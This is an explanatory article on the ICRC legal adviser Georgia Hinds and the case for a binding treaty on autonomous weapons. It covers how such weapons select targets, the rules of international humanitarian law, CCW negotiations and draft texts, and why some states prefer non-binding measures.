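# Georgia Hinds and the case for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons

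## Georgia Hinds, autonomous weapons and the law of war

Georgia Hinds is an international lawyer who in 2024 advised the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in Geneva on new technologies of warfare. These included autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and apply force to targets without further human intervention. In *‘We have a unique opportunity to regulate autonomous weapons’*, a late May 2024 interview with SWI swissinfo.ch, she urged states to conclude a treaty by 2026 that would ban some of these weapons and restrict the rest. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC had set the same deadline in a joint appeal in 2023. States will miss that deadline, although in November 2026 the parties to the main convention on conventional weapons agreed to draft an instrument, without deciding whether it will be binding.

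### Career and public record

Before she joined the ICRC, Hinds advised the Australian government on public international law, including international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. She also served as a reserve officer in the Australian Army and practised commercial law in Brisbane, Sydney and Singapore, according to the ICRC's *Georgia Hinds*, an undated biography. Her earlier ICRC postings were in the Philippines and the Pacific, and the Australian Institute of International Affairs (2018) described her as the ICRC's regional legal adviser for the Pacific. By 14 May 2024 she was in Geneva, where the programme for Geneva Academy's *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision Making* (2024), a public event at ICRC headquarters, listed her as "Legal Adviser for new technologies of warfare". The latest dated description of her in that post is from that month, and she may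 have moved since.

Her public record is small and dates entirely from between October 2023 and May 2024. Most of it concerns decision-support systems, which inform or recommend military decisions but leave the decision to apply force to a person. In the post *Algorithms of war* (Stewart and Hinds, 2023), Hinds and Ruben Stewart, the ICRC's adviser on militaries and armed groups, doubted that such software will spare civilians by giving commanders more time. Their example was the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed ten civilians. The responsible general attributed it partly to a lack of time to study the "pattern of life" around the target. Stewart and Hinds pointed out that people create this pattern by going about their day, and a computer cannot make that happen faster.

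In April 2024 she published *A (Pre)cautionary Note About Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision Making* on the international law blog Opinio Juris. In it, Hinds (2024) accepted that AI software may help armed forces meet their legal duties by pulling together information that a commander would otherwise miss. But she thought it unlikely that a commander could reasonably rely on the output of one system alone.

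SWI swissinfo.ch also overstated her part in "two new reports" on AI in military decision-making by crediting her with both. Anna Rosalie Greipl of the Geneva Academy drafted one, with contributions from Hinds and her ICRC colleague Neil Davison, according to the academy's *New Report on Artificial Intelligence and Related Technologies in Military Decision-Making* (2024). The researcher Arthur Holland Michel wrote the other, the ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*. Hinds spoke on the panel that launched both.

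These works differ in authority. In the interview, Hinds spoke for her employer ("we've called for a new, binding treaty"), so she was stating the ICRC's position in her own words. The Opinio Juris post opens with a note that the views are the author's alone and do not commit the ICRC. *Algorithms of war* falls between the two. It appeared on the ICRC's own blog under the authors' job titles, but Stewart and Hinds separated the ICRC's recommendations from their own analysis, so it is safest to treat that analysis as theirs. The interview is the only one of these works in which she argued for a treaty at any length, so anything more detailed has to come from the ICRC's institutional papers.

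### Why the ICRC has a say in the law

The ICRC is a private association under Swiss law to which states have given public tasks. It calls itself neutral, impartial and independent, and traces its humanitarian mandate to the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Most of its staff work in or near war zones, where they visit detainees, trace missing people and bring relief. The statutes of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, which states helped to adopt in 1986, also make it responsible for spreading knowledge of IHL and preparing its development.

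In practice the ICRC convenes experts, publishes its interpretation of existing rules, proposes new ones and speaks at negotiations. Only states can make treaties, and a state that disagrees with an ICRC interpretation is free to say so, although few dismiss one lightly. In its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC described its approach to weapons as "effects-based", meaning that it raises concerns based on the harm a weapon does to civilians and combatants, or foreseeably would do if no one has yet used it. The ICRC also does not regard the law as finished, and counted seven new IHL treaties in the three decades before 2024.

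The ICRC's neutrality limits what it says publicly about particular armies. When SWI swissinfo.ch asked Hinds about reports that Israel had used AI to find targets in Gaza, she replied that the ICRC generally keeps such matters for confidential talks with the parties. In her published arguments, she therefore discusses kinds of technology and does not judge particular strikes in ongoing wars.

### How an autonomous weapon works

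*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, an ICRC position paper from October 2025, updated in March 2026, gives the fullest statement of the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, which many states share. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure features of the surroundings, such as heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals. The weapon compares the readings with a target profile, a pattern of sensor data that represents a type of target, such as the infrared signature of a kind of armoured vehicle. When the readings match the profile, the weapon strikes without anyone having decided on that particular strike.

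A weapon fits this description if the weapon, rather than a person, selects the target and triggers the force, whether or not it uses AI. A landmine fits because weight or movement sets it off. So do some of the guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles, and the active protection systems that intercept projectiles aimed at a vehicle. A missile that steers itself to a target a person has already picked does not, however advanced its navigation.

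A commander who launches a munition that homes on radar signals gives up the choice of exactly what it strikes, when and where. The commander might send it to circle over a stretch of front for three hours, with a profile that matches the emissions of an enemy air-defence radar. The commander then knows the type of target and roughly the area and period in which the munition can attack. Which radar it hits, and when and where, depends on which enemy crew switches on first. Many such radars are mobile, so one that stood in an empty field at launch may be parked beside a clinic two hours later. Its signal will be the same in both places, so a profile based on that signal contains no information about the clinic or its patients.

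This is an easy case because a military radar is a military objective by nature, meaning that it is military in itself, like a tank or a warship. A house or a bridge, by contrast, is civilian until an armed force uses it, or intends to use it, in a way that makes it a target, and its status can change within hours. According to the ICRC, with the main exception of mines, armed forces today typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and almost always with an operator watching who can step in.

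A remotely piloted drone may look much like the munition in the example, but its pilot watches a video feed, chooses a particular vehicle or person and decides when to fire. The pilot may misread the picture, but a human still makes a judgement about that target at that moment. Some drones can operate either way, so how a drone is being used matters more than which model it is. Hinds judged in 2024 that armed forces were still keeping remote piloting or oversight, even over drones that their makers advertised as capable of autonomous operation.

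Decision-support systems also fall outside the definition, in their case because they apply no force. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions*, a guide to military AI, lists them separately from autonomous weapons, and the ICRC's position paper on autonomous weapons leaves them out. People easily confuse the two in public debate. SWI swissinfo.ch opened its interview about "killer robots" with Lavender, Israeli software that had reportedly identified up to 37,000 potential targets in Gaza. Software that lists targets for people to act on is decision support, so a treaty on autonomous weapons alone would not cover it.

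However, the line is clearer in law than in practice. Stewart and Hinds pointed to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's output without looking for contrary evidence, especially when time is short. In 2003 the American Patriot air-defence system twice fired at friendly aircraft that it had classified as incoming missiles, and investigators found that "operators were trained to trust the system's software". A person who approves whatever appears on the screen is formally in charge but adds little judgement.

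### The rules that already apply

IHL governs the use of autonomous weapons as it does the use of any other weapon, though it contains no general rules written specifically for them. Three duties matter most in an attack.

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Soldiers who are wounded or surrendering are also protected. In the example, the commander must be satisfied that the profile matches military radars and not, say, a civilian airport's radar.

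Even when a target is lawful, the proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. There is no formula for this. Destroying a radar that protects an entire front may justify a risk to bystanders that destroying a spare radar would not, so the judgment depends on both the surroundings and the state of the battle. If a munition will strike at an unknown place two hours from now, the commander has to estimate both in advance.

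Precautions require forces to take all feasible care to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, give warnings where circumstances allow, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. These steps rest on a broader duty of constant care to spare civilians, which Hinds stressed in her Opinio Juris post. The duty applies throughout a military operation, including the planning, and requires commanders to seek out information. One of her examples was the no-strike list, a register of sites such as hospitals that forces must not attack. Such a list helps only while it is current, and an object missing from it is not necessarily a lawful target.

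IHL also bans any weapon that is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. States that belong to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out many of these rules, must check whether new weapons are legal before adopting them.

All these duties fall on people. A machine can carry out technical tasks, but in the ICRC's view the commander must judge whether the attack is lawful and remains answerable for that judgement. States and lawyers disagree about when an attack begins if no one intervenes after activation. The ICRC holds that each strike is an attack that starts when a person activates the weapon, because that is the last moment at which a person can be sure of making the assessment. On this view, the commander must judge every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area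 and for the whole time it is active. A wide area or a long flight may leave more possible strikes than anyone could assess. Those who say the attack starts at the moment of the strike would have to explain who makes the legal judgement then.

### The convention and the consensus rule

States have held most of their talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that had 128 parties in November 2026. The convention's bans and limits are in protocols, which states can add as new weapons cause concern. The five protocols so far cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. A state must accept at least two protocols but can choose which ones, so a protocol on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that accepted it.

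Diplomats began to discuss autonomous weapons at the CCW in 2014. Since 2017 they have met in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is more a meeting of government delegations than a panel of specialists. The ICRC and campaign groups attend and speak, but take no part in decisions. The GGE works under a mandate from the parties to the convention and reports back to them, but cannot adopt a treaty itself.

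Both bodies decide by consensus, which means that a decision passes if no state objects strongly enough to block it, even if some do not favour it. There is no vote, so a single delegation can hold up a report, a new mandate or a protocol that a large majority supports. The usual argument for consensus is that rules on weapons are worth more when the major military powers have agreed to them. But it also gives the states that least want new rules control over the pace, and often over the wording.

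Supporters of a treaty have long resented this. *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems*, an article in the journal *Ethik und Militär*, describes "continued abuse of the CCW's consensus rule" and many states' wish to move the subject to a more inclusive forum. The precedent they have in mind is the ban on anti-personnel mines. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened the restrictions on landmines but could not agree to ban them, and the following year the states that wanted a ban on anti-personnel mines negotiated one outside the convention. The United States, Russia and China have never joined the mine ban.

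The GGE has moved slowly. By May 2023, after nearly ten years of talks, it had produced what the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2023) called "a structure of non-binding prohibitions and limitations". Successive chairs' drafts, known as the rolling text, then grew into the "set of elements" in the group's 2026 report. *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (Travers, 2026) reported that the parties were due to meet in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to consider what could form the basis of an instrument.

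## Why Hinds and the ICRC want a treaty, and what it would say

In her 2024 interview with SWI swissinfo.ch, Hinds said that autonomous weapons urgently need new, legally binding rules. She also said that IHL is "technology-neutral", meaning that its rules apply to any weapon, and that "in that sense there is no regulatory gap". These claims appear to conflict, because if the law already covers these weapons, it is not obvious what a treaty would add. States that oppose a treaty often make this objection.

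### How both claims can be true

Hinds's first claim was only that the law applies to every weapon. A general rule can apply to a weapon and still leave its users unsure what they may do. The ban on indiscriminate weapons, for example, does not specify how reliably an autonomous weapon must recognise its targets, or how long it may operate unattended. The ICRC wrote in its March 2024 *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* that states "hold different views about what limits and requirements" follow from the existing rules. Two armies could therefore field very different weapons and both believe they were obeying the same law.

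The two claims are consistent if some of the proposed rules clarify existing law and others add to it. A ban on autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects would mostly clarify how IHL's existing ban on indiscriminate weapons applies to this technology. A rule that autonomous weapons may strike only military objectives by nature would add to the law. At present, a commander may use any lawful weapon to attack a bridge that enemy troops are about to cross. Under the new rule, the bridge would remain a lawful target, but the commander could not use an autonomous weapon against it.

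Hinds did not draw this distinction herself. She described the new rules mainly as "clarity and guidance" for armies, industry and developers on how IHL applies, and then mentioned wider humanitarian, ethical and security concerns. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) is more explicit and calls for prohibitions and restrictions "additional and complementary to existing IHL". The distinction is harder to maintain in a negotiation, because a state that reads existing law more loosely than the ICRC does will regard many of the ICRC's clarifications as new obligations.

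The ICRC argued in its submission that a binding treaty would bring legal certainty and stability. Without one, it feared, armies would gradually adopt practices that weaken the protections people now have. Its position paper on autonomous weapons also argues for acting early. States renounced certain exploding bullets in 1868 and banned blinding lasers in 1995, in both cases before armies had fielded the weapons, and the ICRC counts these among the most successful weapons bans. States dealt with landmines much later and in stages, and the ICRC concedes that some military powers still will not give up anti-personnel mines before their potential adversaries do. The comparison with early bans only partly fits autonomous weapons, because navies and armies already rely on some of them for defence. It fits best for anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which the ICRC says armed forces do not yet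 typically use.

### The limits of Hinds's argument

Hinds thought armies still piloted their weapons remotely or oversaw them, and she wanted states to set limits while they had that control. She saw a trend towards more complex systems with "expanding operating parameters", so her argument for acting early depends on a forecast that this trend will continue. Sari (2026), a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, agrees with the ICRC's account of how armed forces have used such weapons so far. The ICRC's evidence that practice is changing includes the spread of AI in targeting, work on swarms, and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target.

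Hinds asked for new treaty rules only on autonomous weapons. For AI systems that recommend targets, she relied on existing law. If an attack based on such a system went wrong, she said, the questions would be whether the commander could reasonably rely on its output and took all feasible precautions. Yet she told SWI swissinfo.ch that robots were developing more slowly than AI, and that the less visible advances in AI were the immediate concern. The treaty she wanted would leave out some of the technology that worried her most in the short term. She did not explain the choice, but one difference is that a decision-support system leaves the decision to a person, whose judgement a court or an investigator can examine.

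### Judgement, reliance and speed

Her other writings explain why that person's judgement matters so much to her. They concern software that advises people, so they are not arguments for a treaty on autonomous weapons. But many of the problems they describe would be worse if the software's output triggered a strike without a person's decision.

In her Opinio Juris post, Hinds wrote that AI is most useful where the data are good and the goal is clear. Estimating the effects of a bomb suits AI, because armies have data from tests and simulations. Predicting what an enemy will do is much harder, because there is less data and the enemy is trying to mislead. She thought AI would struggle most with open-ended questions, such as the purpose of a person's act, and warned that a system built for one conflict may not work in another. She recommended checking the output against other kinds of intelligence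 to catch errors built into the system. But once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, it may strike before anyone can make that check.

In *Algorithms of war*, Stewart and Hinds described how a small error can grow as one program feeds another, until it is almost impossible to find where it began. An enemy could also introduce errors deliberately, for example by tampering with a targeting aid so that it labels school buses as enemy vehicles. Human operators will not always catch such mistakes. To illustrate automation bias, Stewart and Hinds cited experienced radiologists whose diagnoses became less accurate when an AI system gave them false results. This evidence supports keeping people involved, but it also suggests that a supervisor watching a screen is a weak safeguard. If so, a treaty that required only supervision would achieve little.

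Stewart and Hinds were also sceptical of speed, one of the main military attractions of AI. Armies sometimes deliberately slow an operation down, a practice known as "tactical patience", because extra time lets commanders find alternatives, including not using force, and lets civilians take shelter. Stewart and Hinds added that staff who receive a finished plan from a machine will understand the situation less well than staff who worked the plan out themselves. The argument hardly applies to a ship's gun that must stop a missile within seconds, and the ICRC does not propose to ban such guns. Better software may also reduce some of the faults that Stewart and Hinds listed in 2023, but it will not stop enemies from using deception or make a pattern of life emerge any faster.

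### The ICRC's proposal

Since May 2021, the ICRC has recommended banning two kinds of autonomous weapon and restricting all others. In its 2024 submission, it suggested treaty wording for these rules.

The first ban covers unpredictable autonomous weapons. A weapon would be banned unless its user could, in all normal or expected circumstances, understand, predict and explain how it will function, particularly what will cause it to apply force, and also predict its effects and limit them as IHL requires. The ICRC had in mind weapons whose software keeps learning after activation, and swarms whose members interact in unplanned ways. The ban would not cover every weapon that contains AI, but the ICRC expects it to cover many that are based on machine learning. The ICRC asks for "a reasonable degree of certainty", and states would still have to agree on how much that is.

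The second ban covers anti-personnel autonomous weapons. As with the first, the ICRC wanted it to prohibit developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring these weapons as well as using them.

Autonomous weapons outside the two bans would remain lawful under conditions. They could attack only military objectives by nature, and users would have to limit how long they operate, over what area and how many times they strike. As far as feasible, a person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off in time. If that was not feasible, the weapon would need a mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself. These limits would reduce the number of possible strikes that a commander has to judge before activation. In 2024 the ICRC asked for limits on place, time and situation, "including to avoid concentrations of civilians". Its later position paper is stricter and would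 allow these weapons only in situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present.

The ICRC also wanted the treaty to bind armed groups fighting in the territory of a member state, and to require members to punish violations. It argued that states should not delay the bans while they work out how to verify compliance, since the Biological Weapons Convention and the CCW's own protocols have no verification system.

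### What the GGE's draft already contained

The Chair of the GGE circulated a draft of the group's final report on 7 July 2026, according to UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office. The ICRC responded to this draft in its August working paper. Much of the draft's substance came from earlier versions, such as the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December. LAWS stands for "lethal autonomous weapon systems", though the December wording also covers weapons that only damage objects.

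Paragraph 25 describes the weapons covered. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the Chair said for the record on 4 September that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A weapon is covered if users give it a class of targets and it picks targets from within that class. The Chair distinguished this from a case in which the personnel themselves have identified a particular enemy formation. The ICRC's 2024 definition was narrower in that it covered only systems "designed to" select and engage targets.

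In the December version, paragraphs 31 to 34 prohibited autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering, weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit (paragraph 32), and attacks on civilians and civilian objects. They also barred states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring systems that cannot comply with IHL. The ICRC attached most importance to paragraph 32, which is close to its own proposed ban on unpredictable weapons. Most of these prohibitions restate existing law, which helps to explain why states with very different policies could discuss them.

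Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September, lists the main components of the draft's paragraph 36, which covered human judgement and control. There must be a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess whether an attack is lawful. Users must restrict the types of target, the time, the area and the number of strikes. Only a person may change the targets or the mission, and there must be a way to deactivate the weapon. The ICRC's proposed restrictions overlap with most of these, but the ICRC would fix the permitted type of target in the treaty, while the draft left that choice to the user.

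Paragraphs 38 and 39, which applied before and during a weapon's service, covered legal reviews, testing in realistic and variable conditions, and whether a weapon's functions are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Those four adjectives had been removed from the December text, and in January Human Rights Watch asked for them to be restored in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026). They were back by July, but the British delegate pointed out that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" are technical terms with no distinct legal meaning, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Australia and Singapore wanted a qualifier such as "adequately" in front of them.

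### The two provisions the ICRC wanted to add

The ICRC called the July draft "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations and urged states to keep it intact. It also said the draft lacked two rules that any eventual treaty would need, and supplied wording for both. It numbered them 35 bis and 36(b) bis, where "bis" marks a provision inserted after an existing one.

Paragraph 36(b) bis would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. The ICRC said that earlier versions of the rolling text had contained this restriction, and cited the December 2025 version as an example, but that version used the looser term "military objects".

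The ICRC used the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers to show why the words "by nature" matter. Suppose a commander learns at nine in the morning that the enemy has taken over a city bus to move troops to the front. The bus is a lawful target while it carries them. The commander launches a loitering munition that can fly for three hours, with a target profile that matches this model of bus. The soldiers get off at ten, and by eleven the bus is back on its usual route, full of passengers. It is a civilian object again, but its shape and heat still match the profile, so the munition strikes it. The munition could equally strike another bus of the same model that never carried a soldier.

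The pilot of a remotely controlled drone could have looked again at eleven and held fire. If the profile had matched a type of tank, the target would still have been a tank at eleven, but civilians might have been beside it by then, so the ICRC also wants limits on time and place. The restriction in paragraph 36(b) bis also has a military disadvantage. At half past nine the bus was full of soldiers and the law allowed an attack on it, but the commander would have needed a weapon whose target a person selects.

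Paragraph 35 bis would ban developing or using autonomous weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted phrase echoes the definition of an anti-personnel mine. Because the ban depends on what triggers the weapon, it would cover a munition that recognises the shape of a walking soldier but not one that recognises tanks, even though striking a tank kills its crew.

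The ICRC's main legal reason is that a person's status can change within seconds, often in ways that sensors cannot detect. Soldiers have no single agreed way to surrender. Canada and the United States treat a white flag as a wish to negotiate, while Belgium and France treat it as surrender. A soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands may produce much the same sensor data as one who is about to lift the rifle and fire. Wounded fighters may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently or stumble towards the enemy for help, and it is illegal to attack them in any of these cases. The ICRC warns that an army using large numbers of autonomous weapons that cannot recognise any of this might breach the rule against fighting so as to leave no survivors.

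Whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities can also depend on motive. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base loses protection if the aim is to help the enemy but not if it is to sell them, and a camera would record the same theft either way. Keeping autonomous weapons away from civilians would deal with this problem but not the others, since soldiers in a trench miles from any civilian may still be wounded or want to surrender.

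The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which autonomous strikes on people would not carry a significant risk of legal violations. This is a judgement about likelihood, not a claim that every such strike would be illegal, and better sensors could weaken it. The ICRC's ethical argument does not depend on the technology. In 2024 it wrote that killing people through a machine process undermines the agency of the person using force and the dignity of the person killed. That argument would seem to apply to the tank's crew as well. The ICRC answers that weapons law has long protected people more strongly than objects. For example, many states have banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines.

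The ICRC also expects these weapons to spread beyond the battlefield. Police forces might acquire them, although human rights law allows force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Deciding whether someone poses a threat, and whether anything short of force would work, requires assessing that person at that moment, which a target profile written in advance cannot do. The ICRC also fears that armed groups and criminals will obtain or adapt the weapons.

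On 3 September the Chair presented a revised draft and went through the main changes. According to the United Nations transcript, these included neither of the ICRC's two provisions. The Chair had also removed the old paragraph 34, on manufacture and transfer. Some delegations would not accept the word "shall" there because it implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal but were willing to continue with the draft. Human Rights Watch, which also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, had told the group two days earlier that such improvements could wait for negotiations.

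## Why some states prefer non-binding measures

The dispute over the word "shall" in the GGE's draft was about whether the rules should be legally binding, which a minority of states has opposed for years. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against, including the United States, Russia and Israel. That leaves roughly fifty governments uncommitted. The opponents include some of the states most likely to build and use these weapons, so their reasons matter more than their number suggests.

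### Who objects, and to what

Russia rejects the widest range of measures. In its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, it saw no convincing reason to set new limits or adapt IHL, and thought it premature to negotiate even "rules of behaviour". A year earlier, its delegate had opposed any binding instrument and any moratorium, according to the United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), a record of the General Assembly's disarmament committee. Russia accepts that human control matters but wants each state to choose how to maintain it. The methods it lists include limits on the type of target, the duration and the area of operation, much the same limits the ICRC would make compulsory.

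Israel also considers existing law sufficient. In its 2024 submission, it argued that control, predictability and reliability are not rules of IHL. In Israel's view, they may help a commander obey the rules, but states should not base prohibitions on them. That position would rule out the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, which depends on these ideas.

In 2024 the United States told the Secretary-General that it was not enough to reaffirm that IHL applies. It said states should agree on how each rule applies to autonomous weapons, and only then ask whether any gaps remain. It also said the time was not right to negotiate a treaty, but it did not rule out negotiating one later.

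American delegates have objected more firmly to the phrase "human control". In March 2026 they rejected it and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an analysis by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani on the Lieber Institute's law-of-war site at the US military academy. The difference matters because an operator with automation bias can control a weapon while exercising hardly any judgement, whereas software that takes over routine tasks may give the operator more time to think.

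India's position is mixed. *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray at the Group of Governmental Experts* (2024) said that India favours binding arms-control law in principle, but that much more work had to come first. Until then, India could support a politically binding text. Its working paper, *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), backed a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons that cannot comply with IHL, a ban that would add little to existing law. India wanted to leave other regulation to national authorities and to exclude weapons already in use under human supervision. Yet it also wrote that delegating decisions over life and death raises the hardest legal and ethical questions, so any framework should regulate weapons designed for use against humans, which the ICRC would ban.

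Several American allies, including Australia, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, have also focused on restating existing law. Canada, another ally, said in 2024 that it was unclear what gaps a new instrument would fill.

China's position is less clear. In 2021 it took no clear stance on whether existing law is adequate, according to *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2021), a briefing paper by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. In a 2022 working paper, China proposed to prohibit only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, free of human intervention throughout their task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate in killing, and able to learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all of these features to be prohibited, an off switch is enough to exempt it. Few commanders would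 want a weapon they could not stop, so China can support a prohibition in principle while giving up almost nothing.

Russia's definition is narrow too. It covers only fully autonomous unmanned systems "other than ordnance" that work without any operator involvement. On a natural reading, that leaves out loitering munitions, which are among the weapons the ICRC worries about.

### What they offer instead

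The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. It sets out ten voluntary measures, and endorsing it creates no new legal obligations. Under these measures, armed forces should be able to audit how they built an AI system, test it throughout its life, and disengage or deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways. The declaration applies to all military AI, including decision-support systems, which the treaty Hinds wanted would not cover. More than 50 states had endorsed it by May 2024, but not Russia or China. That count predates the change of US administration in January 2025, so it is a poor guide to how actively Washington still promotes the declaration.

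The draft articles of 2023 are closer to a treaty in style. The United States submitted them to the GGE with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Like the ICRC's proposal, they take a two-tier approach, prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. But they prohibit only weapons that could never be used lawfully, such as a system designed to target civilians or one whose strikes would always cause excessive civilian harm. Under the rules for other weapons, a combatant who relies on a machine to choose targets must do so in good faith and with due diligence. Whether that reliance is lawful may depend on how well the system is expected to perform, what alternatives exist and how urgent the situation is.

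These tests do not single out weapons that strike people. The article on distinction would even let a commander operate a system inside an area that is itself a military objective, to keep enemy forces out of it. The proposal has since gained sponsors. Czechia, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were among the states that resubmitted it in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

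The objecting states also rely on national reviews of new weapons. The United States requires more than a legal review. Under a Defense Department directive first issued in 2012, senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before fielding, and engineers must test them against adversaries who adapt. Russia points out that the treaty duty to review weapons does not require a state to publish the results or follow a particular method. It opposes a common mandatory procedure and would accept only a voluntary exchange of practice. A careful review can stop a bad weapon, but outsiders usually cannot tell how careful a review was.

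### Is existing law enough?

The United States holds that autonomous weapons create no gap in responsibility, because the duties in IHL fall on people and states. It notes that navies and armies have used systems such as Aegis, Phalanx and Patriot, which can select and engage incoming missiles, for decades without legal controversy. It adds that automatic logs could make a strike easier to investigate.

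The ICRC answers that governments interpret the existing rules differently, a point Human Rights Watch and IHRC were already quoting in 2021. The United States concedes part of this when it asks states to spell the rules out. The remaining dispute is whether the result should be a treaty, and here the objecting states have a reasonable case. Every state is already forbidden to attack civilians with an autonomous weapon, and repeating that prohibition in a protocol would not strengthen it. A treaty would settle disputed interpretations more firmly than a declaration could, but a detailed non-binding text might achieve much of the same effect if armies adopted it in their manuals.

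The argument that IHL already governs autonomous weapons does not answer the ICRC's proposed ban on anti-personnel ones, because that ban would add to existing law. For example, the law may now permit an attack by a weapon programmed to strike armed soldiers in a trench, miles from any civilian, if the commander has good grounds to believe that it will not hit anyone who is wounded or surrendering. The ICRC wants to prohibit such attacks anyway. Its proposal to limit targets to objects that are military objectives by nature would also add to the law, so the argument does not answer that either.

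In 1995, governments agreed on a specific ban on blinding lasers after disagreeing about whether existing law already forbade them. A state that opposes a similar step now has to argue that the new rule would be a bad one. Russia partly does this by saying that the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience cannot be a sufficient reason to ban a weapon. This addresses the ICRC's ethical argument, but not its legal argument that a target profile cannot reliably detect surrender or injury.

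### Could autonomy spare civilians?

The strongest reason to oppose the ban is that it might lead to more deaths. The United States argues that AI can combine data from several sensors to identify a target more reliably, and can choose an aim point and angle of attack that destroy only part of the target. A system that stops an incoming missile can also give commanders time to consider a response. The United States therefore fears that new restrictions would hold back "smart" weapons and leave armies with "dumb" ones that kill more bystanders. Russia adds that machines do not make the errors that an operator's mental or physical state can cause. India and Israel also expect humanitarian benefits.

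Hinds told SWI swissinfo.ch that any claim that technology will make war more humane should be examined critically. People had made similar claims about chemical weapons and drones, she said, and civilians still suffered on a large scale. In her view, humanity in war depends on prioritising compliance with IHL, specifically to protect civilians. She accepted, as in her Opinio Juris post, that some AI systems could help. Her historical comparison is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the present claim is false.

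The war in Ukraine supports her point about priorities. Civilian casualties from short-range drones rose by 120 percent in 2025, to 577 killed and 3,288 injured, according to the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), also by Mako. Some of the Russian drones trail a fibre-optic cable that resists jamming, so the pilot can see the target and abort until the last moment. Russian forces have nevertheless used such drones to hunt civilians. Neither precision nor human control protected people from an army willing to attack them. But because these drones had human pilots, the figures are not evidence that autonomous weapons would do worse.

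The American comparison between smart and dumb weapons leaves out guided weapons whose operators pick the target. These can be as precise as autonomous weapons, and none of the ICRC's proposals would affect them. The relevant comparison is therefore between autonomous and remotely piloted weapons. Autonomy has the advantage where jamming cuts the radio link or a threat arrives too fast for a person to respond. But the ICRC would still allow autonomous defences against missiles, and fibre-optic drones show that an army can sometimes beat jamming without giving up the pilot.

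The remaining part of the argument is that machines might one day tell a fighter from a civilian, or an attacker from someone who is surrendering, better than a frightened soldier can. If so, a permanent ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would cause humanitarian harm. No one has shown that machines can do this in combat, and controlled tests would be weak evidence because an enemy will try to deceive the sensors.

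### Is the technology too new to define?

States that want to wait often first cite the lack of an agreed definition of autonomous weapons. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), India has compared the subject to the convention on international terrorism it proposed at the UN in 1996, which states never adopted because they could not agree on what terrorism is. Iran abstained on a 2023 resolution partly because the draft did not clearly define the weapons. Israel argues that states should proceed slowly because expectations of the technology keep changing. The United States said that states had different views of what the talks should achieve because they had not agreed on what the weapons are.

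The United States has had a working definition of autonomous weapons since 2012, and it is almost the same as the ICRC's. The United States chose to define the weapons by what they do because a definition based on the type of software would soon be out of date. That is a good answer to those who say the technology is moving too fast to define. States also cannot easily argue both that autonomous weapons have a long and uncontroversial record and that they are too new for rules. A state can say that only the newer, AI-based systems are unfamiliar, but the proposed ban on unpredictable weapons mainly addresses those systems.

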